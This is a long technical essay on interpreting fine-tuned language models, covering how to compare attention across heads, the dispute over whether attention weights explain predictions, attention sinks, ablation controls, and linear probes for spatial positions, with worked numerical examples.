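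Suppose a layer has two heads and each divides its attention between two tokens. One head gives the tokens scores of 10 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1. If we apply the softmax in each head, the first token gets weights of about 1.00 and 0.27, which average 0.63. If we average the scores first, we get 5 and 0.5, and the softmax then gives the first token 0.99. This second result mostly reflects the head with the larger scores, although both heads contribute to the model's computation.

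Now suppose that fine-tuning reverses the second head's scores, to 1 and 0. Its weight on the first token rises from 0.27 to 0.73. The divergence between the old and new versions of the layer is 0.13 nats if we average the heads' weights, but only 0.003 nats if we average their scores. When scores are averaged, a layer could therefore look stable only because one head with large scores hides the changes in the others.

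Omitting the division by √d would also distort the attention shares. Keys often have 128 numbers, which makes √d about 11. If 5 and 0.5 were scores before this division, dividing would reduce the gap between them from 4.5 to about 0.4, and the first token's share from 0.99 to 0.60.

Even averaging the weights across heads can hide a change. If one head puts 0.9 of its attention on a shape and another puts 0.1 there, and the two swap these values during training, the average is 0.5 both times and the divergence is 0. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, avoid both problems by applying the softmax first, computing the divergence separately for each head and each token, and averaging only at the end. For the swapped heads, this gives 1.76 nats.

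### What changed in the fine-tuned model

Tahmasbi and colleagues report that fine-tuning changed attention most in the middle of the network, with the highest divergence at layers 16 and 20, and much less in the first and last layers. In these middle layers, the fine-tuned model attended more to # and \* than the backbone did. In nearly all layers, it attended more to the instructions than to the drawings, though the gap was narrower in the middle. They conclude that the layers that changed most are also the most responsible for encoding spatial structure.

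All three observations concern the model after the first stage, which scored slightly below its backbone on the planning task. The shifts in attention were therefore not enough for planning, though they may still reflect better knowledge of single changes, which the planning scores do not measure. The group published no attention comparison for the two-stage model, which planned well.

The second stage may also have changed attention. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) tracked which heads became active in a small mathematics model during training. Supervised fine-tuning activated many heads, most of which stayed active to the end. GRPO activated relatively few, and some of them became inactive again as the reward rose and fell. The two methods also affected largely different heads, so attention after supervised fine-tuning may be a poor guide to attention after GRPO.

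A peak in the middle layers is not a recognisable mark of spatial learning either. Where attention changes most varies between models and tasks, including tasks that have nothing to do with space:

- In BERT, an older language model, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, found the largest changes in the last two layers for all but one of the language tasks they examined.
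- *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (2025) reports a peak at layer 2 after researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to summarise text.
- Li, Sen and colleagues fine-tuned four models on sentiment, question answering and translation, and found a different pattern for each combination of model and task.

The size of the divergence also varies. It peaked at 0.024 nats in GPT-2, whereas Li, Sen and colleagues measured about 7 to 10 nats in Llama-3.2-1B and less than 1 in the larger Llama-2-7B. With such a wide range, a divergence is hard to interpret without a reference value. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) proposes using the divergence between two models that have the same structure, size and training data but differ slightly in how they were trained. A change larger than that counts as relatively large.

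The conclusion that the layers that change most matter most for the task also needs separate evidence. Li, Sen and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the right answers, then tested the 400 highest-ranked connections by replacing the information they carried with information from a corrupted prompt. This reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, and these were often not the layers whose attention had changed most. None of the tasks was spatial and the largest model had seven billion weights, but the result shows that we can't infer a layer's importance from how much its attention changed.

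We would expect a model that compares positions to attend more to # and \*, but we would expect the same of a model that uses the edge rule, which depends on the same two characters. Any method that uses the drawings has to get its information from these characters, directly or through other tokens. The stars mark the start and end of each row and are not part of the shapes, so a model might attend to them to locate the rows, or merely because they mark where one part of the text ends.

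Sorting attention by place as well as by character would be more informative. For example, when the answer is "left", a model that compares positions might attend most to the left edges of both shapes. If we moved both shapes two columns to the right, the answer would stay the same and the attention should move with the edges. A model that attends to # characters in general would also attend to the inside of the shapes.

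The instructions may receive more attention than the drawings partly because they are longer. They contain about 1.8 times as many tokens, so evenly spread attention would give them 64% of the total, though their observed share was higher. They also list the possible answers, and a model writing "quarter_rotation" can copy the label from there. Because the instructions come before the drawings, their hidden states cannot contain anything about the shapes. Information about the shapes has to reach the answer through the drawings or the tokens after them, but it can do so without a large share of the attention. The next section covers the wider dispute over how far attention weights can explain a model's answer.

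### Traces of a narrow training set

The extra attention to # and \* may have another cause. A model that has seen thousands of examples on one subject may carry signs of that subject into everything it processes, whether or not it has learned the task. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such signs in 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The models' training data included risky financial advice, a word-guessing game and documents with false facts about cake baking.

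The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its base model on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the base model's middle-layer hidden state from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences across texts. If fine-tuning affected only how the model processes relevant prompts, these averages should contain little information about the fine-tuning data.

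To interpret an average difference, they converted it into the tokens it makes most likely. For one model trained on the baking documents, these included "Culinary" and "masterful". They also steered the model by adding a scaled copy of the difference to its hidden states while it wrote. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to describe a method of baking cakes.

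An AI agent that had these results and could send the models up to five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with fifty prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing "baking" all the time. To test this on three models, they took the component of each hidden state along the average difference and replaced it with the backbone's value. All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. In the third, the replacement affected predictions of ordinary text about as little as replacing control directions did.

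The training examples at Purdue were at least as uniform, since each was a question about a pair of drawings made from the same few characters. A constant trace could raise attention to those characters even if the model had no internal map of space. In a simplified model of attention, adding the same vector to the hidden state of every answer token changes each query by the same amount. If the new query matches the key of # slightly better, the score of every # rises, wherever it is in the drawing. Raising the score by 1 multiplies the odds of attending to # by about 2.7, so a 0.20 share of attention would become about 0.40.

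This remains a hypothesis, because Minder and colleagues measured hidden states, not attention, and none of their models had a spatial task. Researchers could easily test it by measuring attention to # in hashtags or document headings, where the character doesn't indicate position. If attention rises there as much as in the drawings, the model has probably become more sensitive to the character in general. A rise that occurs only in drawings and depends on the #'s position would be much harder to explain as a constant trace.

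Another option is to mix unrelated text into the training data. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text for every ten training examples, the traces became considerably weaker. With equal numbers, their agents no longer averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. The spatial explanation would gain support if the Purdue model still attended more to # and \* after training on such a mixture, while its accuracy on single changes stayed the same. A tester would have to check the accuracy first, because the mixture can also weaken what the model learns. It did so to some degree in all three models that Minder and colleagues tested, most clearly in one.

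### Controls that would separate the explanations

The Purdue comparison has one fine-tuned model and one backbone. Any difference between them could explain the changes in attention, including familiarity with the format, the vocabulary of the labels and chance. Three further experiments would narrow down the possible explanations.

The most useful control would be to fine-tune the backbone on the same 12,000 drawings with the labels shuffled. The model would see the same characters and practise the same answers, but the answers would no longer depend on the shapes. If its attention still shifted towards # and \* in layers 16 and 20, the shift would not require learning spatial relations. If the shift appeared only with correct labels, familiarity with the format could not explain it.

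A study of other tasks suggests that this control could be informative. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three models trained on sentiment, question answering and translation with up to 40% of the labels wrong against copies trained on correct labels. With wrong labels, the small model Qwen2-0.5B's accuracy on sentiment fell from 94% to 58%. Wrong labels usually changed attention more than spelling or grammar mistakes did, but all the changes were small. So a model can learn a task much less well and still attend to nearly the same tokens. This is a weaker test than a full shuffle, though, because most of the labels were still correct.

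The hidden states in that study were less stable than attention. The researchers compared them using CKA, which is 1 when two models arrange a set of inputs in the same way and near 0 when the arrangements are unrelated. In the cases they compared with a baseline, CKA between models trained on clean and noisy labels fell to 0.11–0.42. If the same holds for spatial training, attention may be the wrong place to look for its main effects. A linear probe for rows and columns, fitted to the hidden states of both the backbone and the fine-tuned model, would be a more direct test.

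The second experiment is to repeat the training with several random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the examples. With 40% of the labels wrong, three runs of Llama-2-7B had sentiment accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. With correct labels, the same seeds gave 94.0% to 94.5%, and the CKA between clean runs was at least 0.89. Clean training on drawings may be just as stable, but with a single run we don't know whether layers 16 and 20 would stand out again.

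Some attention patterns do recur across independently trained models. *RECAP* (2026) ranks the attention heads of models that answer questions about images by how much each head contributes when the model attends back to the image. The rankings had a correlation of at least 0.74 between models, where 1 would mean the same order. A similar correlation for the layers of the Purdue model would make its peak in the middle layers more convincing.

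The third experiment is ablation, in this case switching off the heads whose attention changed most and testing the model again. If those heads encode the layout, accuracy on single changes should fall. But removing any head can do damage, so the result needs a comparison with other heads. Park and colleagues provide an example from mathematics. In two models trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one, they set the outputs of about five to ten heads to zero and measured the percentage of problems solved in two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC:

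| Heads removed | 1.5B model, AIME | 1.5B model, AMC | 7B model, AIME | 7B model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Active only after training | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Active only before training | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Active on trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

The second row for the smaller model is weak evidence that training created heads for mathematical reasoning, because the AIME drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is a single problem out of 30, and the heads from before training mattered more on AMC. Removing the trivia heads reduced the score to zero, probably because the model needs them for almost everything it does. In the larger model, every removal improved the AIME score.

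For the drawings, a fair test would remove the most changed heads in layers 16 and 20, and separately the same number of little-changed heads from those layers. It would measure accuracy on rotations, translations and scalings, and on a task without drawings. If removing the most changed heads reduced accuracy on the drawings much more than removing the little-changed ones, and didn't reduce accuracy on the other task, that would be evidence that the model relies on the most changed heads for the drawings. Those heads could still be carrying out the edge rule, so the test should include problems on which that rule gives the wrong answer.

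## What attention weights can and cannot explain

An attention map shows how much a model attends to each token, and people often read it as a list of reasons for the model's answer. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it describes what actually led the model to its answer. Suppose a model fine-tuned on the drawings answers "left" and attends mostly to the left edges of the two shapes. The map is a plausible explanation because a person comparing the shapes would look in the same places. But if the model then used only the target's edge, as the edge rule does, the map would not be faithful.

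Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights can give faithful explanations. The early experiments mostly used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, and only some of the results apply to transformers.

### The dispute over recurrent networks

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied networks that read a text in both directions and produce one hidden state per word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news stories, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about short texts.

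If attention weights explain a model's predictions, the words with the highest weights should matter most. Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and compared this with a ranking by gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB film reviews, τ averaged 0.37, which means the rankings put about two-thirds of the pairs in the same order, compared with half for unrelated rankings. On posts about hockey and baseball, τ was about 0.1. The attention ranking was no closer to a ranking based on deleting each word in turn.

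They also changed the weights while leaving the hidden states alone. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". Weights that highlighted "was" instead gave the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights typically changed it by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. For many texts in every dataset, they found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. The main exception was patients whom the model judged to have diabetes. For them, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes are decisive.

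In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the importance of attention weights by setting selected weights to zero, rescaling the rest to add up to 1, and checking whether the model's decision changed. In models that attended to whole sentences, 84% to 90% of decisions stayed the same both when the sentence with the highest weight was removed and when a random one was. This is only weak evidence against attention, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. But they also removed items one after another, in order of either attention weight or gradient, until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order took fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

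Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had allowed themselves too much freedom by searching for new weights separately for each text, whereas a trained model has to compute its weights for all texts with the same parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false, and that some of the tasks were bad test cases because attention can't explain much in a model that hardly needs it. When they gave every word the same weight, the score on news topics fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

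They then trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while making its weights as different as possible. This worked, although the weights moved less far than in the text-by-text search. To find out whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones, they gave both to a simple network that reads each word in isolation. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1:

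| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly mark informative words, and the alternative weights mark them much less well, except on anaemia. However, a word can be informative to another network without being the reason for the first network's prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should worry anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation of attention.

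The weights may be harder to change in tasks that depend more on attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights when the task was question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Comparing two drawings also requires a model to combine information from different places, so we might expect this task to behave more like those two than like sorting news stories.

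### Measuring the importance of tokens more directly

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) question the use of attention to find the most important input tokens, since other methods exist for that purpose. Input-saliency methods score each token by its effect on the final output, so they take the whole computation into account, while an attention weight describes only one step of it.

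The simplest method for scoring how much a token contributes to the output multiplies the token's input values by the output's gradient with respect to them. It can fail when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, so the method gives a score of 0 even though the input produced the whole output. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a baseline to the actual input. With a baseline of 0, the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input of 2 gives the correct score of 1. A third method, occlusion, erases a token and measures how much the output changes.

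For the drawings, saliency could provide evidence where attention can't. A model using the edge rule may attend to the lower drawing, but changing that drawing should not affect its answer. If the tokens of the lower drawing have high saliency for the answer "left", the model is doing more than applying the edge rule.

Measuring saliency by erasing a # may produce a drawing unlike any in the training data, and the answer may then change because the input is strange. Moving a whole shape to another valid position avoids this. Bastings and Filippova point out that one score per token is a very limited explanation of a network. Even with perfect scores, we would not know whether the model calculates columns or recognises familiar pairs of drawings.

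### From one attention layer to many

Much of the trouble in recurrent networks arose because they mix information from different words before the attention layer. The hidden state for "waste" also contains information about the words around it, so a weight on that hidden state applies to those words too. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately, τ on IMDB reviews rose from 0.37 to 0.65. Serrano and Smith found that attention was about as good as gradients, or better, in models without such mixing.

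Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, suggest that a recurrent classifier has no incentive to preserve information about each word in that word's hidden state. They added training objectives to encourage this, such as predicting masked words, and conclude that attention can then give faithful explanations. They also tried adding each word's original embedding to its hidden state. A transformer's residual stream does something similar.

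But transformers mix information between tokens in every layer. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) cites evidence that individual tokens quickly lose their identity as a result, so a hidden state in a late layer may no longer correspond reliably to one word. For example, if the answer token attends to a line break in a drawing, it may receive a summary of the row that earlier layers stored there. The attention map would show attention to the line break, which is not part of either shape.

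Attention rollout accounts for mixing, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as one of two standard methods for transformers. It averages each layer's attention weights with the identity matrix, which represents the residual stream, and multiplies the results across layers. Suppose the answer token never attends directly to a #. In the first layer, a line break gives 0.8 of its attention to the #, and in the second layer, the answer token gives 0.6 of its attention to the line break. Averaging with the identity matrix halves these weights to 0.4 and 0.3, so this path gives the # a rollout share of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 in the answer token.

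### Why a large weight can have a small effect

Rollout still counts equal attention weights as equal contributions, but a head multiplies each weight by a value vector before adding the result to the update. The size, or norm, of a value vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a value vector of norm 0.1 contributes a vector of norm 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on a value vector of norm 2 contributes one of norm 0.4. The second contribution is nearly seven times as large, although the attention map gives the first token three times as much weight. Contributions can also cancel if they point in opposite directions.

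Large weights on small values are common because the softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1. When no token in the text is useful to a head, the head can't set all its weights to zero, but it can put most of its weight on a token whose value is close to zero, which leaves the hidden state almost unchanged. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows this with a bound on the size of the update. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that if a head puts all its attention on one token, its update is exactly zero only if that token's value is zero.

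Researchers call tokens that collect attention in this way attention sinks. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), examples include sentence separators in BERT and background patches in image models. In one experiment it describes, changing the softmax so that the weights could add up to less than 1 reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

The first token of a prompt is the most common sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds that it becomes one within two layers, even without the special marker that usually starts a text. Sinks can therefore distort any comparison between early and late parts of a prompt. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) measures how attention falls with distance. In one small Llama model, the token 100 places back received 3.7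 times as much attention as the token five places back, because the sampled token at that distance was the first one in the prompt. The instructions in the Purdue prompts also came first, which may be another reason they received more attention than the drawings.

Sinks may be useful. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that their small values act as a bias shared by all tokens, and reports that removing the sink pattern did not improve performance. Still, the first token can't contain information about a drawing that comes after it. A large weight on it means that the head took little from the other tokens, which may matter, but it doesn't show where a shape is.

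After the attention step, the feed-forward network can amplify a small contribution that pushes the hidden state past a threshold, or ignore a large one. Relevance propagation, the other standard method in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, accounts for this by distributing the final score backward through the attention and feed-forward parts, keeping the total constant at each layer. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) use a simpler correction, multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. A large weight therefore counts for little if changing it would hardly affect the answer. They consider attention useful for an explanation, but agree that it does not directly determine the output.

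### A formal defence of attention

Even within one head, different weights can produce the same update. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a weighted sum of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Such alternatives always exist when the number of tokens exceeds the number of entries in each value vector by more than one. If each vector has 128 entries, they exist for every prompt longer than 129 tokens.

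In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that this does not make attention useless as an explanation. They remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the weighted sum of the values and call the remainder efficient attention. In the example, adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights changes neither their total nor the weighted sum. Removing this component turns both sets of weights into ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. Each possible update has exactly one set of efficient weights, so different efficient weights would have produced a different update.

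The experiments used the simple architecture from the 2019 dispute, not full transformers. Efficient weights gave nearly the same predictions as the original weights, as the mathematics implies. When an alternative model closely matched the original model's predictions, its efficient weights were also similar. Replacing the efficient weights with very different ones changed the predictions.

Efficient weights can be negative, so we can't always read them as shares of attention. Naim and Asher also claim to prove that they are never negative, but with the same three values and original weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the efficient weights are about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The second token's weight also rises from 0.01 to about 0.33, although the head barely attended to it. Efficient attention describes what we could infer about the weights from a head's update, not where the head attended or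 what later layers do with the update.

### Changing attention to see what happens

A more direct approach is to change a working model's attention. Dangal and Shakya did this for function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks). They first showed that some of these tokens affect predictions in OPT-1.3B, a small open language model. Replacing the prepositions before a target word lowered that word's probability more than replacing the same number of content words did, at 16 of the 21 distances they tested.

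Dangal and Shakya then added a constant to the attention scores of all function tokens in every head, which raised the average weight on nearby function tokens by 16% to 24%. This had no clear effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models. The larger Llama model seemed to get worse, and in OPT-1.3B the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They conclude that function tokens contribute through the information in their hidden states, not through the amount of attention they receive.

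That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The average weight rose only from about 0.011 to 0.013, and they confirmed the rise only for tokens five places back, whereas the improvements that failed to appear were at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. Boosting every head at once could also help some heads and disrupt others. The experiment does show that a token can matter to a model even when extra attention to it doesn't help.

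### Looking in the right place and answering wrongly

In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined attention, hidden states and answers in the same set of spatial errors. They tested nine open models that answer questions about images and have one to eight billion parameters. Each image showed two objects, such as a sphere and a cube, and the model had to choose the word for their spatial relation. Some models could reliably choose between "left" and "right" but chose "behind" when the researchers added it as a third option.

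To study this, the group selected 55 extreme cases from seven of the models. Each case combined a model, an image set, a true relation, a wrong option and an added spatial word. To qualify, the model had to answer correctly for every image when given the first two options in either order, and its accuracy had to fall by at least 80 percentage points when the spatial word was added as a third option.

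| Measurement | Two options | Spatial word added |
|---|---|---|
| Images answered correctly in every order of options | 100% | 2% |
| Average probability of the correct option, on prompts that failed with three options | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Share of image attention on the two objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25% | 34% |
| Share of image attention on the two objects, Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.5% | 3.1% |

The models attended to the objects about as much when they were wrong as when they were right, and LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to them more. Across all 55 cases, the attention maps for the two kinds of prompt had an average correlation of 0.978. That figure may overstate how similar the maps are on the objects. According to *BOS Summary* (2026), models of this kind also have attention sinks on image patches with little information. If the same few patches draw much of the attention in both maps, the correlation will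 be high regardless of the attention on the objects. The shares in the table don't have this problem, though they come from a single layer of each model.

Ma and colleagues then fitted linear probes to the hidden state of the last token, from which the model generates its answer. On the failed prompts, the probes identified the true relation 99.8% of the time. When a blank image replaced the scene, accuracy fell to 13.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the probes could not have inferred the relation from the words of the prompt. The probe was also nearly perfect for Qwen2-VL-2B, even though the objects received very little attention in the layer the researchers measured. Information about the objects' positions must have reached the last token in another layer or through other tokens.

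The models attended to the objects and their hidden states contained the right relation, but the models still gave the wrong answer. In 97.7% of the errors, they chose the added spatial word. Adding that word reduced accuracy by 98 points on average, while adding an irrelevant word such as "violin" reduced it by 17, so the extra option alone does not explain the drop.

Interventions helped locate the problem. When the group copied the last token's hidden state from a two-option prompt into the matching three-option prompt, the model gave the correct answer again, provided they made the copy at a late enough layer. On average, the copy had its full effect from about 60% of the way through the layers. They also froze the part of each model that processes images and fine-tuned only the language part on pairs of better and worse answers about a single pair of objects. Accuracy on the selected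 cases rose from 2% to 92%.

The relation was already almost perfectly decodable before fine-tuning, so the models could improve this much mainly by losing their bias toward certain words, without forming a new spatial representation. The cases were extreme by design, and most spatial errors may have other causes, but a similar bias toward particular answer words could affect a model that names moves on a text grid.

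### Attention heads that follow a maze

Attention analysis has been more successful with small transformers trained from scratch on mazes. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* identified "adjacency heads," which appear to help the model find a valid next cell. It also showed that linear probes could reconstruct the entire maze from the residual stream at a single token.

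*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) examined how a maze-solving transformer might build an internal representation of the maze from its prompt. The prompt lists the maze's open connections, each written as two cells followed by a semicolon. In two models, some or all heads in the first layer attended from each semicolon to the two cells before it. The semicolon's position could therefore hold information about both cells for later layers to use.

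If we colour the cells of a maze like a chessboard, every connection joins two cells of different colours. In one of the models, one head attended from semicolons mainly to cells of the first colour, and another mainly to cells of the second. Averaging the two heads would have shown only that semicolons attend to cells, and would have hidden the clearest sign that the heads respond to position on the grid.

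This reading of the maps is more convincing than most because the researchers dealt with several of the problems above. In the first layer, the hidden states have not yet mixed, so attention to a cell's token is attention to that cell. The researchers also calculated the size of the vector each head would write for each cell, instead of relying on the weights alone.

The attention maps still could not show that later layers used the connections. To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to split hidden states into many features, with only a few active at once. They then intervened on the features that represented connections. This provided evidence about what the model uses, whereas the maps had supported only a plausible account of the heads. Li, Zhu and colleagues report that the models build causal world models of their mazes and can reason with more active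 features than they encountered in training.

Fine-tuned language models are harder to study this way. The maze models had one token per cell and no other task. In a language model, a cell may share a token with its neighbours, and a head that follows grid positions may also do something unrelated in ordinary text.

### Using attention maps to find hypotheses

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of plausible hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening. For a model fine-tuned on drawings, the work could go as follows:

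1. Before looking at any maps, write down which parts of the prompt each possible method needs.
2. Examine each head separately at the token where the model chooses its answer, and at earlier tokens that might have collected information for it.
3. Multiply each weight by the size of the vector that the head writes for that token. This makes most sinks disappear from the map.
4. Move the shapes and check whether the attention moves with them. Do the same with the backbone, which may already have had the pattern.
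5. Block the attention from the answer token to the tokens in question, and measure accuracy on problems where the edge rule fails. For comparison, block the same amount of attention to other tokens.

If accuracy falls much more in the first case than in the comparison, the model probably needs that route. If accuracy doesn't fall, the hypothesis may be wrong, or other heads may carry the same information. It is therefore worth blocking several candidate heads together before rejecting the hypothesis.

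## Training a linear probe to read positions from hidden states

Because attention weights don't show what information a token receives, researchers use a linear probe to test what its hidden state contains. They run the model on many inputs with known positions, store the hidden states, and fit the probe to predict the positions from them. They then test the probe on inputs they didn't use to fit it.

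### From hidden states to coordinates

The first step is to choose the variable that the probe will predict. On a grid, this could be an absolute coordinate (a shape's column), a relative vector (how many columns the target lies from the current state) or a heading. If probes can read the columns of two shapes, another probe can read the difference between them, because the difference of two linear formulas is also linear. However, a probe may be able to read the difference even when no probe can read the individual columns. The difference is enough to answer "left", so a failed probe for absolute columns wouldn't show that the model lacks spatial information.

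Headings need more care because they wrap around, so 359° and 1° are nearly the same direction but far apart as numbers. Suppose a hidden state stores the heading as a point on a circle. A linear probe could recover the sine and cosine exactly, but a linear probe for the angle itself would reach an R² of only 0.61 if all headings are equally common. Someone who probed only for the angle might conclude that the model represents headings poorly.

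The researcher then chooses a token and a layer. The token has to be at or after the end of the text that determines the position. For a place name this is usually the last token, since the hidden state at "New" can't depend on whether "York" or "Delhi" follows. Most studies fit a separate probe at each layer. A researcher who reports only the best layer should select it without using the test data, because the highest of many noisy test scores usually overestimates how well that probe performs.

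Running the model on n inputs gives a table A, with one row per input and one column for each number in the hidden state. A second table, Y, holds the true positions. The simplest probe uses the weights W that bring AW as close as possible to Y. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so with only 400 inputs this probe can almost always fit the training positions exactly, even if they are shuffled first. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore not evidence that the hidden states encode position.

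Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights. It minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the solution is

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. If each hidden state had only one number, x, the formula would reduce to w = Σxy ÷ (Σx² + λ). With Σxy = 50 and Σx² = 100, a penalty of 100 halves the weight, from 0.5 to 0.25. With Σxy = 5,000 and Σx² = 10,000, the same penalty lowers it only from 0.5 to 0.495. The penalty therefore mainly shrinks the weights on directions in which the hidden states vary little, where a chance pattern could otherwise produce a large weight. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the probe on part of the training data and keeping the value that best predicts the rest.

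The test set should contain places or layouts that are absent from the training set. Prompts that describe the same layout should all go on the same side of the split. On a small grid, the individual cells will still appear in the training set, so a harder test withholds whole cells. The imaginary model from the first section gives each of 25 cells its own direction, at right angles to the others. A probe fitted on 20 of those cells would learn nothing about the remaining five and would predict positions near the average for them. If a probe places withheld cells correctly, the hidden states must already have some spatial order.

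### How large an error an R² leaves

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variable's variance. On a 4×4 grid, the columns 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25. A typical error of 0.3 cells gives a squared error of 0.09, so R² is 1 − 0.09/1.25, or about 0.93. At an R² of 0.40, the typical error is still about 77% of the variable's standard deviation, since the square root of 0.60 is about 0.77.

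| R² | Error as a share of the spread | Typical error, 4 columns | Typical error, 20 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | 0.1 cells | 0.6 cells |
| 0.93 | 26% | 0.3 cells | 1.5 cells |
| 0.40 | 77% | 0.9 cells | 4.5 cells |
| 0 | 100% | 1.1 cells | 5.8 cells |

A probe with the same R² can predict the right cell on a small grid but the wrong one on a large grid, so a study should also report the error in cells or kilometres.

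R² can also be negative. If a probe placed every shape exactly three columns too far to the right, its R² on the 4×4 grid would be 1 − 9/1.25 = −6.2, even though it put all the columns in the right order. The correlation between predicted and true positions would be 1, so both measures are worth reporting.

### What a non-linear probe adds

A probe should be too simple to work out the position by itself, and a linear probe can only multiply the hidden state's values by weights and add them up. The model's own layers also begin by applying matrices to the hidden state, so they can easily read anything a linear probe can.

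A linear probe also yields a direction for each variable, which researchers can compare with other directions. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "above" and "below", which should point in opposite directions if the hidden states are organised like space. The same study fits a small neural network alongside each linear probe and treats a large gap between their scores as a sign that the model encodes positions non-linearly. A heading encoded as a point on a circle would produce such a gap, because the small network can convert the point into an angle and a linear probe cannot. But a gap could also arise because the small network computed some of the spatial information itself instead of reading it from the hidden states.

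### A map of the world in Llama-2

The best-known study of this kind is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). It used three datasets of place names and coordinates, covering 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The world dataset included cities, natural features and buildings, but left out places whose Wikipedia pages had few readers. Three more datasets covered dates, such as the years historical figures died.

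Gurnee and Tegmark gave each place name to Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and fitted ridge probes to the hidden state of the name's last token. For the New York data, they kept all locations within one complex, such as a university, on the same side of the train-test split. The table gives R² on unseen places, using hidden states from 60% of the way through the layers. The non-linear probe was a neural network with 256 neurons.

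| Model | Probe | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| | Non-linear | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | Linear | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| | Non-linear | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.230 |
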